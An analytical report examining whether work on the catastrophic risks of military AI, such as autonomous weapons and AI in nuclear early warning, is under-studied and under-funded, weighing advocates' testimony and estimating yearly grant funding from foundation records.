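# Is military AI under-studied and under-funded relative to its catastrophic risks?

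## The claim, who has made it, and what would test it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from planning supply runs and sifting intelligence to guiding weapons. Armed forces have used it for decades. During the first Gulf War, the US military scheduled its transport with a program called DART, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that it had quickly repaid thirty years of investment in AI. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke (2022) describe this example in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a book chapter from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

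In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) describes AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones as already reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East. Since at least 2020, researchers and advisers to donors have argued that the worst outcomes military AI could lead to, including nuclear war, get too little study and money. Whether they are right depends on what "too little" means and on which systems and dangers they have in mind.

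An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones flew at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia beyond their operators' control. Their software was trained to detect fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) calls this the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, though the civilians were not the target.

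A decision-support system analyses data or recommends an action, such as a target, and leaves the decision to a human. The best-known American example is Project Maven. The Department of Defense set it up in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning, according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. The human is a weaker safeguard if they have only seconds to decide, or if they suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

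A less visible use is in early warning, where software might, for instance, search satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch. Early warning is part of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or releases nuclear weapons. Mistakes here leave little time for correction. Altmann and Sauer (2017) recall in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that during the Cold War, enemy warheads would have arrived 10 to 30 minutes after a warning, and that human and technical errors in the warning systems caused several scares.

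### Humanitarian and strategic risk

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia illustrate humanitarian risk, the risk of unlawful or avoidable harm to individuals. The humanitarian concerns of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) are harm to civilians and combatants, the difficulty of complying with the laws of war, and the ethics of leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. A false missile alarm illustrates strategic risk, the risk that military AI makes great-power or nuclear war more likely or worse. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) gives the usual example, in which AI speeds up both sides and so leaves less time for human judgement in a crisis. The report describes putting AI into nuclear command and control as the most serious long-term danger.

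Strategic risk is the more obvious route to a global catastrophe. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define such a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. They chose one million because an influential earlier definition left the cutoff open between 10,000 deaths, which might be too few, and 10 million, which would certainly be enough. A strike on a petrol station would fall far short of any of these thresholds, but a large enough number of cheap drones might come near them.

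The humanitarian side has a large, organised constituency. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 civil society organisations, wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, notes that states have debated the subject for more than a decade, mainly in terms of humanitarian law. Keaten's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, written for the Associated Press, reports that the two organisations have renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who supports limits and addressed the UN talks in 2015, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the early focus on weapons that hit civilians by accident was "a strategic mistake". He means a mistake of campaigning, but the remark fits a common complaint about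 where the attention went.

### The claim since 2016

That complaint is older than 2020. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who had wanted a ban on machine kill decisions since the late 1980s, objected in 2016 that the debate focused on morals and law and paid too little attention to the danger of war itself. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, describes rival networks of automated weapons that might start a war by accident and then escalate it faster than anyone could stop it. Altmann and Sauer made the same observation the next year in a security-studies journal. They found a "rapidly expanding" literature on the technical, legal and ethical sides of autonomous weapons, while the effect on peace and strategic stability had, with some exceptions, received "comparably little systematic attention". By strategic stability they meant the absence of arms races and of pressure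 to strike first in a crisis.

In November 2020, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, brought the claim to effective altruism. Donors in this movement, which tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, pay for much of the research on catastrophic risk. Aguirre had a "strong impression" that parts of the movement doubted the subject's importance, and he wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020) to change their minds. He called the issue "relatively neglected" because few organisations worked on it intensively and the public knew little about it.

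Aguirre added that he had never seen the sceptical case in writing, but Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* had argued in August 2017 that effective altruists should not put effort into a ban. In the comments, Aguirre thanked a critic for earlier posts that he had found only after finishing his own. He listed the objections he had heard: autonomous weapons might do more good than harm, nobody can stop them, or they are "somebody else's problem" and a poor use of effort. A footnote adds that advocacy might antagonise the US military and reduce advocates' influence on other matters. Aguirre answered the "somebody else's problem" objection, which is the one about priorities, by arguing that the stakes are high and that a treaty would be practice for governing more powerful AI. He did not compare what donors were spending on this with what they were spending on other things.

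The wording that later authors echo comes from Christian Ruhl at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In May 2022 he published *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, and the executive summary, Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, calls the risks of AI-enabled warfare "under-studied and under-funded". It gives three reasons for calling the issue neglected:

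- The largest organisations focus mostly on humanitarian issues and leave strategic threats relatively neglected.
- Few people study matters such as automation bias and strategic stability, and they receive even less funding. The field is short of talent and has room for more money.
- The most popular remedy, a formal treaty or "killer robot ban", is not the most tractable one.

The remark about the treaty differs from the other two because it bears on tractability rather than neglectedness. Neglectedness is a measure of how few resources a problem already receives, which donors use as a clue to what additional resources would achieve. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in resources would solve. If campaigners are pursuing the wrong remedy, their money is badly spent, but the field could still be well funded. Grant records and staff lists could confirm or refute the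 other two remarks, which concern what organisations work on and how many researchers there are.

Ruhl recommended confidence-building measures and research on strategic risks. Confidence-building measures are steps that rival states take to lower the chance of miscalculation, such as a hotline, a notification or a code of conduct. He wanted donors to start with the states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps in bilateral talks, and to worry less about including every state.

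Maas and his co-authors posted their chapter a month after Ruhl's report and made a narrower complaint. They wrote that research on global catastrophic risk had paid "relatively little attention" to military uses of AI, with "only a few exceptions", of which they cite three. They explain that when researchers in this field thought about dangerous AI, they mostly pictured future general-purpose systems from civilian laboratories, and when they thought about military technology, they looked for analogies, such as how scientists kept secrets or how arms control treaties held up. Hardly anyone asked directly whether existing military AI could cause a catastrophe. The complaint covers only this research community, and scholars of nuclear strategy may have been asking that question all along.

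Other authors identify different gaps. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) tell machine-learning researchers that autonomous weapons have received "comparatively little attention of late" next to the risk from superintelligent AI. They worry that countries will start more wars if these weapons mean they lose fewer soldiers. The sequel, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), calls the effects of AI on combat systems, military decisions and the norms of warfare "understudied", though it grants that the subject has "broad policy attention". It finds that attention short on technical knowledge and calls for AI researchers to be involved at every stage of regulation. A position paper from June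 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, continues this argument.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the most specific version of the claim. It is about military AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself. Dubber and Lazar argue that AI safety researchers and military ethicists have both underestimated this threat. The safety researchers write in general terms about losing control of a future superintelligence, and the ethicists write about physical weapons, which run out of fuel and ammunition. The earlier papers support this point, since Aguirre and Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) both set cyberweapons aside as a distinct issue. But Dubber and Lazar use a looser definition of catastrophe than Maas does. Their definition, which they borrow, refers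 to "enormous losses" and puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale. The tsunami killed somewhat more than 200,000 people, well short of a million.

They also concede that there is some scholarship on catastrophe and military AI, which deals with strategic weapons and above all AI in nuclear command and control. They consider the danger of a rogue AI in charge of such weapons "well understood". Three years earlier, Ruhl had told donors to concentrate on strategic risks, including the effects of autonomous systems on nuclear stability. The two positions are compatible only if the unexplored risks lie outside the launch decision itself, for example in how faster conventional weapons affect a crisis between nuclear powers.

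The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, makes a similar complaint. Its *Safety and War* says the AI safety conversation "remains silent" on what are arguably the highest-stakes risks. Unlike the others, AI Now is mainly concerned that militaries field systems without evidence that these comply with human rights law or basic safety engineering.

Autonomous weapons have since received more attention. Looking back after four years, Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) observes that they are now part of political and public discourse for the first time. Effective altruists, whose indifference had troubled Aguirre, are discussing them too. The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page lists 27 posts since 2017, 15 of them from 2026. Eleven of those appeared between 14 February and 1 March, most of them about a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic,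 which did not want its models to kill without a human in the loop. Comment on a news story is no substitute for research on strategic risk, but claims about attention that were accurate in 2020 or 2022 need checking again.

### How much the testimony is worth

Nearly all of this is testimony from authors who say that a gap exists but rarely count anything. Their knowledge of the field is a reason to take them seriously, since someone who has spent years reading about autonomous weapons will notice which topics have few papers.

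Many of them also stand to gain if readers agree. Founders Pledge raises money for a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund that makes grants in this area, and Aguirre's institute campaigns on it. Academics have a milder version of the same incentive, because a paper is easier to publish if it fills a gap, and they tend to find one in their introductions. Dubber and Lazar, who acknowledge funding from the Australian Research Council and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, had no fund to promote, but their paper would have much less of a point if both camps had already seen the danger. AI researchers who conclude that regulation suffers from a lack of AI researchers may be right, but they also have an interest in that conclusion.

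The concessions are more informative than the complaints, because an author looking for a gap has no motive to exaggerate how much work already exists. Altmann and Sauer conceded that the legal and ethical literature was growing fast, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues said in 2024 that others had discussed the ethics "at length". Maas, Matteucci and Cooke report that autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons have received most of the attention. Together with what Dubber and Lazar say about nuclear command, these accounts suggest that coverage is uneven. There is plenty of work on law and ethics and less on how military AI might bring about a great-power war, though a fair amount of that smaller body of work concerns nuclear weapons. I would not make a stronger claim from testimony alone.

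The number of people making the claim also adds less support than it seems to, because many of them know each other. Gubrud and Altmann had jointly called for a prohibition in 2004, and Altmann and Sauer both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Altmann co-founded. Maas and his co-authors refer readers to Ruhl's report. There is also a selection effect, because hardly anyone writes an article to say that a subject gets about the right amount of attention. Bogosian comes closest to dissenting, but he thought that effective altruists should not do the work, not that it already had enough money.

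The boldest statement of neglect comes from a 2023 workshop at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Officials, officers, scholars and people from AI companies spent the day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems, and on a simulated crisis between China and the United States. At the end, one participant remarked that more person-hours had gone into the subject that day than in all the time before. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* repeats the remark and adds, "I think this is true."

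Nobody can check the estimate. The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so the speaker is anonymous and nobody can ask what the estimate was based on. The notes do not record how many people were in the room. No one logs the hours spent thinking, and defence ministries may have done relevant work in secret.

If fifty people attended for eight hours, the meeting took 400 person-hours, or ten working weeks for one researcher. For the remark to be true, all previous work on the subject would have to total no more than that. Yet CNAS had already written the draft paper that the participants came to discuss. In it, CNAS examined the clauses of a 2014 US-China memorandum, among other agreements, and found a definition of "military vessel" that seemed to exclude uncrewed ones. Some participants had also recently attended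 a Track II dialogue with China, an unofficial meeting of experts from rival states who often report back to their governments.

Taken literally, then, the remark is probably false. As an exaggeration by someone who knew the field, it is still some evidence that few people had worked on the details. The notes also make a better supporting claim, which readers could test, that most earlier writing on such measures for AI had stayed abstract. Their author was not disinterested, since Founders Pledge had helped to pay for the project and the same page asks for donations to the fund.

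### Four meanings of "too little"

Better evidence exists, but which evidence matters depends on the claim. "Under-funded" has at least four meanings, and they call for different data.

| Risk-reduction work on military AI gets... | Data that would test this | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| little in absolute terms | Totals of money, staff and papers, with a clear rule for what counts | Whether a small total is too small |
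| little beside capability spending | Budgets for military AI, and the share that goes to making it safer | How much safety work a given weapon needs |
| little beside other catastrophic risks | The same totals for nuclear war, pandemics and other AI risks, plus estimates of how large each risk is | Whether more money would help equally in each field |
| less than the amount at which another dollar does equal good elsewhere | Estimates of what the next grant would achieve here and in the best alternative | Little about priorities, though the estimates may be very uncertain |

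Risk-reduction work here means research, testing, diplomacy or advocacy that aims to make harm from military AI less likely or less severe. Even the total spent on "autonomous weapons" is hard to establish, because it depends on how they are defined. Aguirre leaves out AI that only helps humans to identify targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, include systems that only advise on lethal force, so Project Maven is on their list.

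Spending on the treaty campaign is hard to classify because Gubrud, Aguirre and Ruhl disagree about what a treaty would achieve. Gubrud wants a ban to stop an arms race between nuclear powers. Aguirre believes that an international agreement could ease many of his concerns and that "lesser measures" are unlikely to do much. On their view, money for Stop Killer Robots counts as spending on strategic risk, whatever the campaigners' motives. Ruhl thinks a treaty is less promising than the kind of lesser measures Aguirre doubts. If he is right, much of the campaign's budget should not count. Two people could therefore use the same list of grants and report very different totals for strategic risk.

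Capability spending is money for building, buying or fielding military AI. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, writes that the Pentagon has been spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technologies. Any budget for dialogues and hotlines will look small next to that, but a hotline costs far less than a fleet of drones, so one would expect a large gap even if governments took the risk seriously. Some spending also counts as both capability and risk reduction. A test that shows whether a drone can recognise a tank makes the weapon more useful, and it may also prevent an accident.

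Comparing military AI with other catastrophic risks comes closer to what a donor needs, but the result depends heavily on which risks are chosen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues chose superintelligent AI, which received an unusual amount of attention in 2024. A critic who replied to Aguirre suggested other new military technologies, such as hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyberweapons, because they raise similar worries. Military AI might look neglected compared with superintelligent AI but well supported compared with these other military technologies. Funding totals also mean little without some estimate of how dangerous each risk is, and the categories overlap. For example, a grant to keep nuclear crises from escalating may reduce the risk from military AI without mentioning it.

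Settling priorities requires comparing what another dollar would do in each field. Suppose military AI work receives $10 million a year and work on some other risk receives $100 million. If the next million for military AI would pay for meetings that governments ignore, while the next million for the other risk would prevent accidents, then the smaller field already has too much. If the effects were reversed, the larger field would have too much. Ruhl's claim that donors can have an "outsized impact" is about what additional money would do, but his reasons are mostly about how few people work on the subject and what they work on. A small field often offers cheap opportunities that nobody has taken yet, but it can also be small because the people who looked found nothing useful to do.

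Bogosian's objection also applies here. If efforts to restrict autonomous weapons do more harm than good, they should get no funding, however little they get now. There could still be a good case for funding better testing, or talks about nuclear warning systems. The value of extra funding can also differ between humanitarian and strategic work. A donor might find that another dollar for the treaty campaign adds little to what 270 organisations already do, while another dollar for research on crisis escalation adds a great deal, or the other way round.

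## Grants for reducing the risks of military AI

Funders have no standard category for work on the risks of military AI. One foundation may file a study of AI in missile warning under nuclear security, another may file it under AI safety, and a third may file a grant for a weapons treaty under human rights. Anyone estimating total funding has to work from lists that funders drew up for other purposes.

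Some funders keep a public database that lists each grant's recipient and amount, and often a sentence on its purpose. Others publish the figures in annual reports or press releases. In the United States, private foundations must also list every grant in a yearly tax filing, which usually appears a year or more after the grant is paid. Individual donors and governments don't file an equivalent list.

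The next step is to read each grant description and code the work as about military AI, partly about it, or not about it. Searching for keywords would be less reliable. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists a $450,000 grant to Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation, for a simulator that uses "multi-agent artificial intelligence" to test ways of calming a nuclear crisis. A search for "artificial intelligence" would catch this grant, although the researchers are using AI as a tool, not studying its dangers. The same search might miss a $500,000 Carnegie grant, described in Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025), for work on technologies that can find and track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Those technologies probably include software that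 sifts sensor data, but they come under the label "emerging and disruptive".

### Where counts go wrong

Grants are easy to double count because funders often share projects and each announces its part. Inter Mediate, a charity that runs back channels between hostile governments, received a grant through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of foundations led by Carnegie Corporation of New York. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the consortium's grant as $440,000. Carnegie's list of its own grants has $400,000 for Inter Mediate, and Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* has $40,000. All three describe the same $440,000, but a researcher who added them up would record $880,000.

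Whole announcements can also be double-counted. On 29 January 2026, Carnegie announced 20 grants worth $8.2 million, and the consortium announced 12 worth $5.44 million. Eight of Carnegie's grants, worth almost $3.0 million, are its share of the consortium's awards, so the two lists total about $10.7 million, not $13.6 million. The consortium had also pledged up to $10.2 million at its launch in April 2025, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Adding that pledge to both lists would count some of the money a third time.

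Regranting has a similar effect. In the year to March 2025, most of the Stop Killer Robots campaign's money came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which passed it to Mines Action Canada to hold on the campaign's behalf. The campaign then gave $232,280 in small grants to its own members, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. The same dollar could therefore appear in four sets of accounts.

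Unpublished grants, by contrast, make the total too low. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field, reports two grants missing from the public database of Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety. One was $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, and the other was more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. A grant of $100,000 could easily be missing too. The Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's organisation, describes its *2025 grants* as only "some of the institutional grants" it made that year.

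Grant records do not include work that an organisation does with its own staff. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative has a new in-house programme, FutureSafe, which will study the implications of AI for the modernisation of nuclear weapons, among other tasks (NTI, 2025). The programme also covers AI and biology, so even a full set of accounts would leave its spending on military AI uncertain.

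In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave $2.3 million in general support, which the recipient may spend as it likes, to the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. The center's mission is to lower the risks from "transformative AI", and it is also a partner in a Carnegie project on AI in nuclear operations. Outsiders can't tell how much of the grant supports work like the Carnegie project, and counting all of it rather than none changes the total by more than most of the grants in this section do.

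The remaining problem is that grant labels can hide work on military AI. Open Philanthropy gave $101,187 over 18 months to CNAS, a Washington think tank, for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on confidence-building measures for military AI. Few grants fit the subject better, but this one is listed under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Grants labelled as nuclear can also cover AI. Carnegie Corporation of New York's grant record *The New York Times Company* describes a two-year grant for opinion pieces on nuclear weapons, whose planned topics include the link between those weapons and AI.

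### Grants with a clear connection to military AI

CNAS received two more grants for this purpose in 2023. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge gave it $100,000 to examine whether rival navies and air forces could agree on rules for encounters between autonomous craft. On the fund's advice, the German charity Effektiv Spenden added $100,000 from its long-term fund. This second grant paid for the workshop where a participant made the remark about person-hours. Including the Open Philanthropy grant, CNAS received about $300,000 for work on the remedy that Ruhl had recommended to donors. Founders Pledge also supported the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which wrote about such measures with OpenAI.

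The fund gave $1.67 million to ten projects in 2025. None has military AI as its main subject, even though Ruhl was one of the fund's two leads that year. The largest grant, $400,000, is for work on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun. Pacific Forum, a research institute, received $250,000 for talks between American, Russian and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons and grand strategy. Most of the AI grants address other dangers. They fund dialogues on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do), work on AI and biological risks, and journalism. The closest to military AI is a $100,000 grant to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy, which trains arms control specialists, to add advanced AI to its curriculum.

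Ruhl may not have changed his mind, since talks that calm nuclear crises may also reduce the risk from military AI. But if the people who argued in 2022 for funding work on military AI spent nearly all of their $1.67 million on related problems three years later, they either found better opportunities there or found few good projects on military AI itself.

Larger sums have come from the Future of Life Institute and Carnegie. In September 2024 the institute gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, for an 18-month project on AI and global risk. Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) lists the project's subjects as nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cyber security. More than 300 people attended the workshops, which the project's final report, Federation of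 American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), divides into four themes: biosecurity, cyber, nuclear risk and military integration. Nuclear risk and military integration fall under military AI as this report uses the term. During the project the federation also published separate papers on AI in nuclear command and on military integration, which appear on the page for its *AI & Global Risk Gala*.

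In January 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York, which calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, asked for proposals on how new technologies affect nuclear risk. That October, it announced seven grants totaling $3.2 million (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). Only one is explicitly about AI, a $500,000 grant to the Arms Control Association and its partners for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. Four others, also $500,000 each, cover emerging technology in general, such as its effect on leaders' decisions in a nuclear crisis, and the remaining two are about space.

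*Firebreaks*, in which the European Leadership Network, one of those partners, introduces the project, notes that a decade of analysis has "extensively explored" how AI in nuclear operations could make a crisis less stable. The partners propose to add a menu of specific options for preventing this. Applicants have reason to describe their subject as unexplored, so the admission deserves some weight in assessing the claim of neglect. It is consistent with what Dubber and Lazar wrote about nuclear command, that the danger is fairly well described and the remedies less so.

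In December 2025 Carnegie also gave the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 for an "AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator". According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, the 24-month grant pays for boot camps and mentoring for 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year. The stated reason is that most nuclear experts outside government lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence and arms control. Ruhl had made a similar point in 2022, saying that the field was short of talent.

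It is harder to tell how much of the consortium's funding goes to military AI. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported at its launch that AI and space would be particular concerns. Longview Philanthropy, a founding member that advises wealthy donors, puts "particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection" in its own grantmaking, according to its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Yet none of the 12 projects in the first round has AI in its title, and several deal with nuclear weapons in orbit. The closest is a $385,000 grant to Perry World House, at the University of Pennsylvania, for confidence-building measures between the United States and China that include "emerging technologies". A newer member, the Global Challenges Foundation, lists military uses of AI among the risks it wants to reduce (*GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*),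 and the second round may give AI more attention.

### The treaty campaign and public money

Stop Killer Robots became financially independent in August 2025, when it began operating as a Swiss association. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives an income of about CHF 1.2 million from then until December, of which CHF 721,000 was donations and CHF 478,000 grants. The association spent only about CHF 481,000 in those five months and ended the year with a surplus of CHF 735,000, which suggests that some of the income was meant to last longer. Spending is therefore a better guide to its annual budget than income. At the same rate, spending would come to CHF 1.16 million a year, or about $1.4 million.

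That is a small head office for a campaign with 301 member organisations in 76 countries. The figure excludes what members such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch themselves spend on the subject, which may well be more. The campaign has also widened its remit beyond autonomous weapons to include decision-support systems, so its budget now covers more of military AI than it did when Ruhl wrote.

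Governments also fund this research, but they rarely publish the amounts. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) depends on voluntary contributions. In *AI and International Security*, a UNIDIR report that maps the risks as groundwork for confidence-building measures, Puscas thanks the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft for supporting the programme that produced the report. The programme also covers other technologies, and the acknowledgement gives no amounts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which has studied AI and nuclear risk since the late 2010s, receives core funding from the Swedish government, and the share that goes to AI is again hard to separate from the rest.

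The Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative had paid university social scientists for unclassified security research since 2008, including some on autonomy and AI. In March 2025 the Pentagon scrapped its social-science portfolio, cancelling 91 studies, and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. Its announcement mentioned migration, climate change and social trends, so military AI can only have been a small part of the loss. But $30 million is about as much as all private donors gave for nuclear security in 2021, and even a few per cent of it would have been a large grant for work on military AI risks.

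The US government still funds research on making AI itself safer. AI Forge, a programme that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, offers American universities about $1.5 million per award for a year's research on how to interpret, control and test AI systems. A single award exceeds some reasonable estimates of all private giving to reduce the strategic risks of military AI. It is doubtful that the awards should be counted as funding for that purpose, because the research applies to AI in general and would also help the Pentagon field AI that works.

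### AI safety and nuclear security

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, has a table of 13 AI safety funders. Their giving for 2025 adds up to about $566 million, and they expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Neither sum is exact:

- Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The $1 billion it expects to give in 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics.
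- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million for 2026 is an estimate. Its programme includes biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people, and by November it had not published a list of grants.
- Some money appears twice. One fund in the table made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, whose own $6 million is another row. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $16.0 million in general support in October 2024, and both organisations have rows.

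Manifund thinks the overlaps make little difference overall, and the figures support this. Without Coefficient, the table still shows a rise from $157 million to about $850 million. Part of that increase is targets that funders may miss, but even half of it would be very fast growth.

Private funding for nuclear security, by contrast, has fallen. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, quotes yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants: $45.9 million in 2016, $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Most of the recorded drop came before the MacArthur Foundation, one of the two largest funders, left the field, though its departure is the usual explanation for a fall from about $50 million a year to $30 million. MacArthur announced its departure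 only in July 2021 and planned to keep giving about $10 million a year until 2023. The figures may also overstate the drop, since the latest years in such a database are often incomplete.

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used the same database and put private giving at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur had supplied $15 million. She expected a gap of only $5 million after 2023, because Longview was planning to give $10 million a year. Much of that money was to come from a fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed a few months later. The decline began decades earlier. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, note that the number of American foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. Both work for PAX sapiens, a member of the new consortium, which they present as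 a way to reverse the trend.

The decline in nuclear grants may matter more for military AI than any of the grants with AI in their titles. The people best placed to study AI in missile warning are mostly nuclear specialists, and their institutions depend on nuclear grants. The loss of around $20 million a year is many times larger than everything Carnegie and the Future of Life Institute have since given for AI and nuclear risk.

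### A low and a high estimate

The table below uses these records to estimate the yearly rate of giving around the end of 2025. The low estimate includes only grants clearly about military AI and strategic risk, and divides mixed grants by theme. The high estimate counts every doubtful grant in full, includes the treaty campaign, and allows for money missing from the lists. Where a grant's length is unknown, both estimates use two years for Carnegie and the consortium and one year for everyone else. Both exclude older grants, such as those to CNAS.

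| Source of money | Low, $ million a year | High, $ million a year | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute to the Federation of American Scientists, $1.5 million over 18 months | 0.50 | 1.00 | Low counts two of the four themes, high counts all |
| Carnegie, AI in nuclear operations, $500,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Entirely about military AI |
| Carnegie, AI-nuclear accelerator, $400,000 over 24 months | 0.20 | 0.20 | Entirely about military AI |
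| Carnegie, four grants on emerging technology, $2.0 million | 0 | 1.00 | High treats all emerging technology as AI |
| Consortium, Perry World House, $385,000 | 0 | 0.19 | Same |
| Founders Pledge, four borderline grants, $800,000 | 0 | 0.80 | Ending nuclear wars, the three-way nuclear talks, the arms control curriculum and a US-China dialogue on AI |
| Future of Life Institute, two grants that are hard to code, $593,000 | 0 | 0.59 | High treats both as military AI |
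| Stop Killer Robots | 0 | 1.44 | Spending from August to December, scaled to a year, at $1.25 to the franc |
| Governments and Microsoft, for AI work at UNIDIR and SIPRI | 0 | 2.00 | A guess of $1 million for each institute |
| Unpublished grants, in-house work and campaign members' own budgets | 0 | 7.47 | A guess that the lists miss half of the total |
| **Total** | **0.95** | **14.94** | |

The two grants that are hard to classify went to recipients that could plausibly spend the money on military AI or on something else. They are the $242,981 grant described in Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology* and the $350,000 grant described in Future of Life Institute's *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025).

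The estimate ranges from about $1 million to about $15 million a year, and the range is wide mostly because of judgement calls. Nearly two thirds of the high total comes from the two rows that are guesses. The low total is best read as a minimum because it doesn't allow for missing grants, and counting the general support to the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment could more than triple it.

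If a researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads, the low estimate would pay for about five people and the high one for about 75. Both sums are small for a danger that could include nuclear war, and tiny next to the Pentagon's spending on capabilities.

In 2025 AI safety received nearly 40 times the high estimate of funding for work on military AI and about 600 times the low one, and the gap has almost certainly widened since. If donors still give around $30 million for nuclear security, work on military AI gets about a thirtieth as much on the low estimate and half as much on the high one. Half would be a respectable share for one technology, though some of the same grants would be in both totals. The claim that military AI is under-funded compared with AI safety is therefore well supported, provided that money for AI safety does not also reduce military risk. Some of it probably does,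 since armed forces now use commercial language models, and research that makes those models more reliable could make their military uses safer.

The comparison with AI safety may also miss military work funded by AI safety grants. Coefficient alone made 232 grants in 2025 from the two funds in Manifund's table, and a few of them may concern military uses, as the old CNAS grant did. If 2 per cent of the $566 million went to such work, that would be $11 million, more than the total of all identified items in the high estimate. Manifund has since launched Trace, a database of more than 4,900 AI safety grants. Checking each one for military work would narrow the range of estimates more than any other single step.

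Ruhl's complaint that strategic threats lose out to humanitarian issues also depends on how the grants are classified. The Stop Killer Robots office spends about $1.4 million a year, while the grants that are clearly about strategic risk total just under $1 million. Adding the borderline grants brings the strategic total to about $3.4 million, which is more than the office spends, though perhaps not more than the campaign and all its members spend. The complaint was probably easier to defend in 2022, before Carnegie's call for proposals on emerging technology, the accelerator and the Future of Life Institute's $1.5 million.

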